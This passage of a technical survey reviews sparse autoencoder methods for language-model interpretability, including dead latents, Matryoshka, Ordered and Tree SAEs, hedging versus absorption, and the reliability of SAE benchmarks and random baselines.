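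Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built from 1,024 known atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active per input. Few latents died when the atoms were independent. When every atom shared a large common component, so that any two were about 26 degrees apart, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE died at an L0 of 16. At that rate, an SAE with 1,024 latents would have about 24 left alive, although the data used all 1,024 atoms. This overlap is extreme, and they trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that usually accompanies it.

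That loss is one of several remedies. It trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. Resampling gives dead latents new weights during training, and ghost gradients send them an artificial training signal. Chaudhry and colleagues propose to change the penalty instead:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2$$

The squared term keeps similar latents in use together. Suppose two identical latents have to supply a total activation of 2. The L1 penalty is 2 however they divide it, but the squared penalty is 4 if one latent supplies all of it and 2 if they share it equally. The weights $w_i$ reduce the L1 penalty for latents with high average activation and raise it for those with low average activation, by up to ten times in the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. This can eliminate a latent whose activation is low early in training, so the weights take effect only after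 a warm-up period.

In the synthetic test with overlapping atoms, the new penalty reduced the share of dead latents to 41%. On Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, it reduced the share from 13.9% to 1.3% at an L0 of about 32. At an L0 of about 16, however, 6.6% of latents were dead with the penalty, compared with 2.3% for TopK. Autoencoders trained with the penalty also explained less variance than TopK at every L0 reported for the two language models.

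### Counting the live latents

Skierś and colleagues offer a direct test of the shortcut. They took pictures that an image generator had produced from one prompt about a monster, and calculated how the prompt's representation would have to change to turn one picture into another. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on 50,000 of these changes, which are gradients rather than activations, and counted the latents that fired at least once:

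| Width | Live latents | Share alive |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the extra capacity goes unused, and they choose the smallest width as the most efficient. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but the number of live latents grows by 41% to 49% with each doubling of the width, with no clear slowdown. Using that number to estimate how many concepts the data contains would give 1,497 at a width of 2,048 and six times as many at 65,536.

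The training method matters too. These are the approximate live counts that follow from Chaudhry and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, where every SAE had 131,072 latents:

| Target L0 | TopK: live latents | TopK: variance explained | New penalty: live latents | New penalty: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15,700 | 0.505 | 58,500 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 26,000 | 0.580 | 72,100 | 0.400 |
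| 128 | 25,800 | 0.656 | 79,600 | 0.469 |

At a target of 128, one method leaves three times as many latents alive as the other, for the same layer and width. The SAEs with more live latents reconstruct the activations much less accurately, so their count isn't clearly the better estimate. The smaller count isn't reliable either, because it includes TopK latents with practically identical directions, and other latents may have died even though the model has features for them to represent. Chaudhry and colleagues note that 400 million tokens may be too few to activate very specialised latents.

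Even if the number of live latents levelled off, the result would be hard to interpret, because the additional latents might be dying in training. If the number kept rising, the cause might be feature splitting, or latents tiling a manifold as in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. Chanin and colleagues added latents to a trained SAE and checked whether the old ones moved. This tests more directly whether a dictionary is too small, though it doesn't give the number of features either.

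## Training one dictionary that can be used at several sizes

Description length and the number of live latents are both unreliable guides to choosing a width. Another approach is to postpone the choice by training one wide SAE whose latents have a fixed order, so that the first 2,000 latents, the first 6,000 and so on each work as a dictionary. The first $m$ latents are called a prefix.

### The Matryoshka SAE

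Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The researcher picks a list $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, the last of which is the full width. The encoder runs once, and in the main experiments BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. The decoder then makes a separate reconstruction for each prefix, using only the active latents in that prefix, and the loss adds up the errors:

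$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $b$ is the decoder's constant vector. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents.

The latents that each prefix adds to the previous one form a level. With five prefixes, a latent in the first level affects all five errors, while a latent in the last level affects only one. The smallest prefix has to reconstruct every input without the later latents, so training fills it with directions useful on many inputs. Later latents only have to reduce the remaining error, so they can specialise.

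The same loss discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, with the general latent in the first of five levels and the specific latent in the last. An absorbing SAE represents the token "short" with only the specific latent, which contains both directions. The full reconstruction is perfect, but the four smaller prefixes have no active latent, so each has a squared error of 2. If the general latent also fires, each of those errors falls to 1. Absorption therefore uses one fewer active latent but adds 4 to the loss.

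In a toy model with 20 latents and a hierarchy of known features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost cleanly. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

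### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For their main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on 500 million tokens. They compared them with six other types of SAE. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

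The small loss in reconstruction is expected, because an SAE that is prevented from absorbing features needs more active latents to represent the same input. At higher L0, where more latents are active, the gap in how well the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions mostly closed.

On 35 classification tasks, each using a single latent, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the alternatives at low L0. They also did much better on two tests that switch latents off. Targeted removal tests whether switching off one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Spurious-correlation removal tests whether switching off latents can stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's. As the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka scores held steady or improved,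 while other SAEs' scores often fell.

The absorption and splitting figures come only from first-letter tasks, which have an unusually clear hierarchy. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an L0 of 150 or more is too high for a model with only 512 dimensions, but this doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage at low L0.

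Five prefixes made training about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also tested variations of the design, using 200 million tokens per SAE:

- **Number of levels.** Three levels preserved the model's predictions better than five but absorbed more. Ten absorbed slightly less, but predictions and interpretability scores were much worse.
- **Weights.** Weighting each error by the number of latents its level adds brought predictions close to BatchTopK's, but made absorption and spurious-correlation removal worse.
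- **Separate training.** Preventing the errors of larger prefixes from changing earlier latents reduced absorption at low L0, but probing and predictions got worse.
- **Random prefix lengths.** Drawing new lengths for every batch gave about the same scores as fixed lengths, with slightly worse probing and spurious-correlation removal.

The last result is surprising, because random lengths expose the SAE to many more dictionary sizes. But this comparison used SAEs with only about 16,000 latents, and Bussmann and colleagues had found that design choices mattered less at that size than at 65,000. The result suggests that random lengths aren't worth using at moderate widths, but it is weaker evidence about large ones.

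The auxiliary loss normally trains all dead latents on the full SAE's error. A prefix of 128 latents leaves a much larger error, which a dead latent in that prefix needs to help reduce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculated a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, which worked better, especially at low L0.

### Small prefixes hedge

A small prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge, meaning that they mix parts of features that have no latent of their own into the existing latents. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. First-letter absorption tests wouldn't detect the hedging, because a hedging latent can still fire on every word it should.

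The latents most exposed to hedging are also active most often. In one Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, an average of 32 of the 36,864 latents were active, and 22 of those were among the first 2,304. Ordinary SAEs with 2,304 latents hedged strongly in the earlier experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

The earlier example with two features shows how the loss causes this. In that example, 30% of inputs contain only feature 1 and 10% contain both. Suppose that the first level has one latent, tilted from feature 1 towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, and that a second latent completes the reconstruction when both features are present. If the smaller prefix's error has weight $\beta$, the total is

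$$\beta\,\big[0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)\big] + 0.3\sin^2\theta$$

This is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\beta/(1+\beta)$. The latent tilts by 4 degrees at $\beta = 0.25$, by 9 degrees at equal weights ($\beta = 1$), and by 17 degrees when $\beta$ is very large, as in an SAE with only one latent. It tilts even though two clean latents would reconstruct every input perfectly. Lowering $\beta$ therefore reduces hedging, but it also weakens the pressure against absorption, which this calculation leaves out.

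*HiPACE* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for dictionaries whose smallest level has one latent. In its model of a general feature with several specific ones, the average activation contains part of every specific direction, so the argument that the first latent will match the general feature needs an extra assumption, for example about how the data are centred. *SAE++* (2026) adds that, in an idealised linear model, every larger prefix reuses the directions of the smaller ones, so a poor early direction remains in the dictionary at every size.

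#### Reweighting the levels

Chanin and colleagues propose weighting each prefix's error so that hedging and absorption cancel. This could work because hedging adds some of a specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one general and three equally common specific features, a weight of $\beta = 0.25$ for the inner level gave almost perfect latents. Training started from the correct solution, so the result shows that the weight can keep an SAE near that solution, but not that training would find it.

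Absorption and hedging balanced less exactly when the specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contained the general feature. The best single weight, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest specific feature and slight hedging of the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but have not tried it.

On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The loss for the largest prefix had a weight of 1, and the weight for each smaller prefix was a fixed multiple of the weight for the next larger one. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. Across ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either 0 or 1 on targeted removal, splitting and single-latent probing, and absorption stayed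 low. Results on spurious-correlation removal were better with higher multipliers. The researchers could not explain this difference, since spurious-correlation removal should measure much the same thing as targeted removal.

This seems to contradict the weighting test by Bussmann and colleagues, in which smaller weights for small prefixes made the latents worse. The results may differ because that test reduced the weights much more. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest of five prefixes gets about a third of the largest one's weight. If the other test used the standard five levels, its smallest prefix got only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. Mild reweighting therefore looks worthwhile, though the best multiplier may differ for other models and prefix lengths.

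### Giving every latent its own place

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. This is partly because latents within a level have no order. Swapping two of them leaves the loss unchanged, so two runs can arrange the same latents differently.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom by treating every latent as its own level. Their Ordered SAE adapts nested dropout, which Rippel and colleagues introduced in 2014 for ordinary autoencoders. Nested dropout picks a prefix length $\ell$ at random and drops every latent after it. Averaged over all lengths, the loss is

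$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ND}} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\| x - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i v_i \Big\|_2^2$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the probability of keeping $\ell$ latents. The Ordered SAE first applies TopK to the whole code and then cuts it off after latent $\ell$.

In a linear autoencoder with no more latents than dimensions, the ordinary reconstruction loss determines only the space that the decoder directions span, and many sets of directions span the same space. Nested dropout also requires the first direction to be the best possible on its own, the first two to be the best possible pair, and so on. If the directions are perpendicular, the only solution is the principal components of the data, ordered from most variance explained to least.

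#### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem for sparse codes. Suppose that each data point is a noiseless, non-negative combination of at most $m$ atoms from a true dictionary, and that any $2m$ of its atoms are linearly independent. By their theorem, any dictionary that minimizes the nested loss then contains the true atoms, ordered from most to least frequent.

But the proof never shows that the lowest loss puts the atoms in order of frequency. For example, one feature might occur in half the inputs with strength 1, and a perpendicular one in a tenth of the inputs with strength 5. The one-latent prefix has an error of 2.5 with the common feature first but only 0.5 with the rare one first, so the loss is lower when the atoms are not in order of frequency. The hedging calculation also counts against the theorem, because the nested loss there is lowest at a tilted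 direction even though the true dictionary would reconstruct everything. The theorem is therefore not a reliable guarantee without further assumptions about how strong features are and how they occur together.

#### Agreement between runs

Wang and colleagues match the latents of two dictionaries one to one and measure stability as the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. They measure orderedness as the rank correlation between the positions of matched latents in the two dictionaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

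On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, Ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.81 with the true dictionary, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. Their similarity between runs was 0.66, versus 0.57 for ordinary SAEs. They also had the lowest reconstruction error, less than a third of the ordinary SAE's. This surprised the researchers, because ordering restricts the possible solutions. The other SAEs may have been poorly trained. In a second synthetic test, with 32 features, all the main types were about equally stable when features were nearly equally common. Ordered SAEs still recovered more of the feature order, but had a higher reconstruction error.

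On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine training runs, Ordered SAEs reached an orderedness of almost 0.8, while Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes stayed around 0.5 beyond their first level. Early latents were also more stable in Ordered SAEs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-70M, Ordered SAEs were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes only for roughly the first 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes were more stable still.

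Late latents probably do worse because few prefixes include them, so they receive little training. When Wang and colleagues trained two Ordered SAEs from the same random weights on different texts, the two dictionaries had their latents in almost exactly the same order. They suspect that the late latents had barely changed during training. Agreement that comes from shared starting weights is not evidence that either dictionary found the model's features.

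The same weakness complicates Wang and colleagues' stitching test, which adds latents from an SAE with 65,536 latents to one with 4,096. For BatchTopK SAEs, 74% of the added latents lowered the error, compared with 34% for Ordered SAEs. They conclude that small Ordered SAEs miss less than small BatchTopK SAEs, but an undertrained latent would also fail to lower the error.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

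A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents early but doesn't record which specific latents belong to them. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give latents in later layers a parent in an earlier one:

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A latent can fire only when its assigned parent fires, so absorption between the two is impossible. A latent whose parent is an artificial root doesn't have this constraint. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

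A child latent may die if its parent rarely fires, so during training the method moves dead children to parents with a large total error relative to their number of children. In a test with four layers, 8% of one layer's latents were dead without this step and almost none with it. That test used an auxiliary loss on every layer, while the main SAEs used it only on the first layer to improve reconstruction. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs still have many dead latents compared with other types of SAE.

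Cao and colleagues also show that a parent latent can fire whenever its child does without the two forming a hierarchy. One parent latent responds to words such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly whenever another latent responds to "Republican" or "Democrat". They therefore train a classifier to find the direction of the child's concept, and require both parent and child to be among the five latents most closely aligned with that direction.

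They compared Tree and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 Small at three widths:

| Width | L0 | Absorption, splitting and composition | Valid parent-child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 8 | Tree SAE better | Tree SAE finds more |
| 24,576 | 32 | about equal | Tree SAE finds more |
| 49,152 | 64 | about equal | Tree SAE finds more |

Composition here means that latents share information, as a "red triangle" latent does with a "red" latent. L0 rises in proportion to width, so the Tree SAE's advantage at 6,144 latents could come from either the narrow dictionary or the very low L0. At 24,576 latents, the Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

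The size and sparsity of each layer in a Tree SAE still have to be chosen. Cao and colleagues set the sizes by hand and copied each layer's L0 from a trained Matryoshka SAE, rounded to a whole number. For the four-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, the layers had L0 values of 21, 5, 4 and 2.

### Picking a prefix after training

A researcher can shrink a Matryoshka dictionary without further training by keeping the first $m$ latents, with their encoder weights and decoder directions, and the decoder's constant vector. The best values of $m$ are the prefix lengths used in training, because latents within a level have no meaningful order. An Ordered SAE, or an SAE trained with random prefix lengths, can be cut at any $m$.

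Cutting the dictionary also changes L0. In the SAE with 36,864 latents, the five prefixes had an average of 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32 active latents. A smaller dictionary should generally have a lower L0, but the training doesn't ensure that 22 is the right L0 for 2,304 latents.

Bussmann and colleagues compared each prefix with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same width and L0. The separate SAEs explained more variance, but the gap between the two in how well they preserved the model's predictions narrowed for larger prefixes. The main tests of absorption and probing used the complete Matryoshka dictionary, so they don't show whether a small prefix has better latents than a separate narrow SAE. Someone who knows in advance that 2,304 latents are enough may be better off training an SAE of that size.

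One training run produces all the prefixes, so a user who is unsure which size to use can compare them without retraining. With labelled data, the user can test every prefix on the task and keep the smallest one beyond which performance stops improving. Without labels, the user can keep the smallest prefix whose reconstructions degrade the model's predictions by no more than a set limit, or the prefix with the shortest description length, counting the bits needed to correct its remaining error.

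Many users can keep the whole dictionary, reading the early latents for an overview and the later ones for detail. Google seems to use nesting this way. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs with an additional Matryoshka loss, yet Google still offers them at several separate widths.

### What stays fixed

The researcher still sets the maximum width, the prefix lengths, the weights and the average L0 before training. Prefix lengths vary widely even between SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, uses the same two inner prefixes for Matryoshka SAEs of every width:

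| SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Prefix lengths |
|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720; 65,536 |
| Chanin and colleagues | 128; 512; 2,048; 8,192; 32,768 |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 4,096; 16,384; full width, up to 524,288 |

In the widest of these SAEs, 97% of the latents belong to the last level, where nesting gives them no order.

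The loss weights also need tuning. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a nested SAE whose inner latents reconstruct the average activation over a conversation turn, while the full dictionary reconstructs each token. The researchers tried five weights for the inner loss, from 0.25 to 4, and chose 1 because reconstruction worsened at both ends of the range.

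Only the maximum width limits which features a user can find after training. The user can shrink the dictionary by keeping just a prefix of its latents, but finding a feature that has no latent at full width requires training a new SAE.

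## Testing whether adaptive methods give more faithful concepts

An adaptive SAE can score higher than a fixed one because it has more active latents on average, more training or a better random initialization, rather than because it adapts. The score may also be a poor measure of whether its latents match the language model's features.

### What a fair test needs

Take the claim that latents are more faithful when L0 varies between inputs than when a TopK rule fixes it. A fair test of this claim would meet five conditions:

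1. Both SAEs have the same width and the same mean L0, measured on the evaluation text. Setting the same target isn't enough, because a threshold can change L0 after training.
2. Both train on the same activations for the same number of steps, with similar compute and a similar search for good settings.
3. The researchers train each SAE several times from different random weights and report how much the scores vary.
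4. They give the same tests to an SAE with random parts, to find out what score is possible with little learning.
5. They measure something other than reconstruction, since training already minimises reconstruction error.

Such a test still wouldn't show whether the right inputs got the extra latents. To find out, the researchers could train another SAE with the same values of $k$, shuffled between inputs. If this SAE did just as well, predicting $k$ for each input would have no benefit.

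Claims about dictionary size need a comparison across widths. If a method learns a dictionary of 5,000 latents, the researchers should also train fixed SAEs with, for example, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 latents, each at its own best L0. The learned size is convincing only if the smaller and larger fixed SAEs both do worse than the one with 5,000 latents.

Published comparisons meet some of these conditions, but none seems to meet them all. AdaptiveK and its baselines had different mean L0 values. SoftSAE nearly matched its baselines in L0 but not in training time, and only one result is reported per setting. Bussmann and colleagues matched BatchTopK and TopK in width, $k$ and tokens, but tested only reconstruction and its effect on the language model's predictions. The two best-controlled studies are *SynthSAEBench*, which has known features and repeated runs but no TopK SAE, and *Sanity Checks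 for Sparse Autoencoders*, which has TopK and random baselines. Neither varies the width for a given model or dataset.

### Data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 because they considered toy models too small and tests on language models too noisy to compare SAE designs. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of some of the benchmark's 16,384 features, which point in random directions. These features have several properties that make them hard to recover:

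- They overlap. An average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which is roughly the overlap that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.
- Some are much more common than others. The most common feature has a base rate of 40% of inputs, and the rarest 0.05%.
- Most belong to a hierarchy. There are 128 trees with 10,880 features between them, in which each general feature has four special cases, down to three levels below the root. A special case occurs only together with its general feature, and never together with its siblings.
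- Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a width of only 4,096 latents because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. The standard benchmark therefore measures how well a dictionary performs when it is too small, and can't test whether a method finds the right size.

The main score for directions, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With 4,096 latents, it is

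$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |\cos(v_j, f_i)|$$

where the sum runs over the matched pairs of decoder direction $v_j$ and feature $f_i$. The F1 score measures whether latents fire when their features are present. An SAE can do well on one and badly on the other, for example if its directions are right but its latents fire too often.

The benchmark covers five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering features, while matching pursuit SAEs were best only at reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar results on every measure. Many Matryoshka latents rarely fired at an L0 of 15. The ranking held when the researchers changed the correlations, the frequencies or the depth of the trees, but plain L1 SAEs had the highest MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely.

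Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the matching pursuit result to what they call superposition noise. When features overlap, each feature in an input also has a small component along many features that are absent. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time to fit what remains of the input, so it can select a latent whose feature is absent. More overlap creates more of these accidental fits, which would explain why matching pursuit's reconstructions improved with overlap while those of the other SAEs got worse. They ran matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps on every input, so the result gives reason to distrust the greedy encoder but doesn't test adaptive stopping.

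The other four types all let L0 vary between inputs. The benchmark's ranking therefore shows which adaptive SAEs do better than others, but not whether varying L0 is better than fixing it.

### Adding TopK to the benchmark

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a run on the same synthetic data with a TopK SAE. Its recovery score takes the highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions and averages it:

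| Type of SAE | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ | Variance explained, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in how they divide active latents among inputs, so comparing them is close to a direct test of per-input adaptivity. TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per input, did much better.

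TopK also led in the same researchers' simpler test with 3,200 independent features. When feature frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other types recovered 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK found them but BatchTopK recovered only three. The number of features still varied between inputs, mostly from about 16 to 24, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, could adjust to this variation. The researchers suggest that a hard limit on every input leaves training less room to settle on a wrong dictionary, but they didn't test this.

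The two studies rank even the types other than TopK differently. Matryoshka was the best type in one and the worst in the other, so the absence of TopK from the original benchmark doesn't fully explain why they disagree.

A difference in L0 accounts for some of this. At $k = 100$, the SAEs had about three times the true L0. A score based only on directions doesn't penalise latents for firing too often. In later tests on this benchmark, MCC stayed high at high L0 while F1 fell. But Matryoshka also came last at $k = 20$, which is within the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

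The rest probably comes from the width, the score or the training. The paper doesn't state the width for this run. A latent halfway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them, so 4,096 latents could average only about 0.5 over 16,384 features. If the recovery score averages over all features, TopK's 0.825 requires a much wider SAE than the benchmark recommends. If it averages over latents instead, BatchTopK's 0.322 is far below the MCC of 0.56 or more that SAEs reached with the benchmark's training recipe. That recipe includes JumpReLU settings tuned for synthetic data and a special auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs, while *Sanity Checks* reused the settings from its simpler experiment.

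The ranking of adaptive SAEs therefore depends on the set-up, and TopK's lead still needs to be confirmed under the benchmark's recipe. This would be quick to check, since each SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 processor.

### What SAEBench measures

For language models, researchers mostly use SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests. One part of the audit ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds:

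| Test | What it checks | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept, on 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one latent | the same, on 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity and leaves others alone | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires | 0.016 |
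| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | whether switching off latents removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | whether switching off one concept's latents leaves classifiers for other concepts intact | 0.083 |

The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. If two SAEs are each scored once and their scores differ by less than this, the difference could easily come from the random choices made during evaluation. For TPP, this threshold is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

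Training adds more randomness. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each and calculated 34 scores for every SAE. On only seven scores were the differences between designs clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents and RAVEL disentanglement. On several of the remaining scores, a different design scored best with each of the three training seeds. A researcher who trained each design only once could easily have recommended one that scored best by chance.

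### Scores that fall as SAEs improve

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also built artificial versions of three tests for 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. These are the rank correlations between the test scores and MCC:

| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents) | +0.55 | +0.82 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
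| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row uses tasks that combine features the SAE has room for with features it doesn't. TPP with 10 latents, a standard setting, had no relation to feature recovery. It correlated better (+0.42) on a control task about features the SAEs were too narrow to have latents for. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR with 10 latents than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs did, even though SCR looks usable at that setting. On altered versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

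On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents also fell during training, as did SCR scores with 10 latents for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends not using either test to evaluate SAEs.

This weakens some of the evidence for adaptive designs. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on targeted removal and spurious-correlation removal comes from these tests, as does part of the case for reducing the weight of small prefixes, in a study that Chanin co-wrote. SoftSAE's lead at high L0 comes partly from a similar test. The audit doesn't affect the evidence that both designs have lower absorption, because it left out the absorption test, which targets one specific fault.

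Sae-probes is the most reliable test in the audit, but Chanin warns that it still separates variants of the same design poorly. Probing accuracy can also saturate early. In the synthetic version with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs with equal probing scores therefore may not have equally faithful latents.

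### What random SAEs can do

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers asked how well an SAE can score when part of it stays random. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE alongside normal ones, using the same data, width, L0 and initial settings. One has fixed random decoder directions and another a fixed random encoder. In the third, decoder directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting directions stays at 0.8 or above. These are average results over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

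| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization. The researchers conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

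That conclusion is sound for RAVEL and automated interpretability, but the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong overall. Across the two language models tested, the trained SAEs had significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better RAVEL scores in 20. Some of the near ties also depend on comparing the trained SAEs with whichever baseline did best on each test.

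The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A latent with a random decoder direction still has a trained encoder, so it can learn to fire on a real concept, and probing depends only on when latents fire. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. Randomizing the encoder disrupts probing the most, and the trained SAE clearly outperformed that baseline.

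A small lead on RAVEL or automated interpretability is weak evidence that an adaptive SAE has more faithful latents. AdaptiveK's success at editing facts, for example, would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also tested a version with a nearly random decoder. *Sanity Checks* recommends running all three baselines for any new design and considering the gap between the design and the baselines separately on each test.

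TopK led on synthetic data but had no visible lead on Gemma-2-2B, where its restricted versions also scored close to the fully trained SAE. The researchers take this to mean that the lead was an artefact of the synthetic data. But they also argue that these tests can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, so the tests could miss a real advantage. On the same layer, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were practically tied. Both explained 0.852 of the variance, and their RAVEL scores were 0.720 and 0.722.

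### Agreement between training runs

If latents reflect the language model rather than the accidents of training, separate runs should find many of the same ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this for TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. They trained three SAEs at each of three values of $k$, using a billion tokens. A latent counts as stable if both other runs contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

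| $k$ | Latents that never fire | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 64% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 56% |
| 256 | 69% | 3% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at $k = 256$, since just 16% of the live latents were stable. When Lim and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to a level based on chance matches, the share of matched latents rose only to about 15%. The collapse may occur because Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions. With 256 active latents, an SAE can reconstruct an activation well from many different sets of directions, so two runs can learn different sets.

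The low stability at $k = 256$ therefore doesn't contradict the estimate that the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250. An L0 of 200 is 39% of the dimensions in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Gemma-2-2B.

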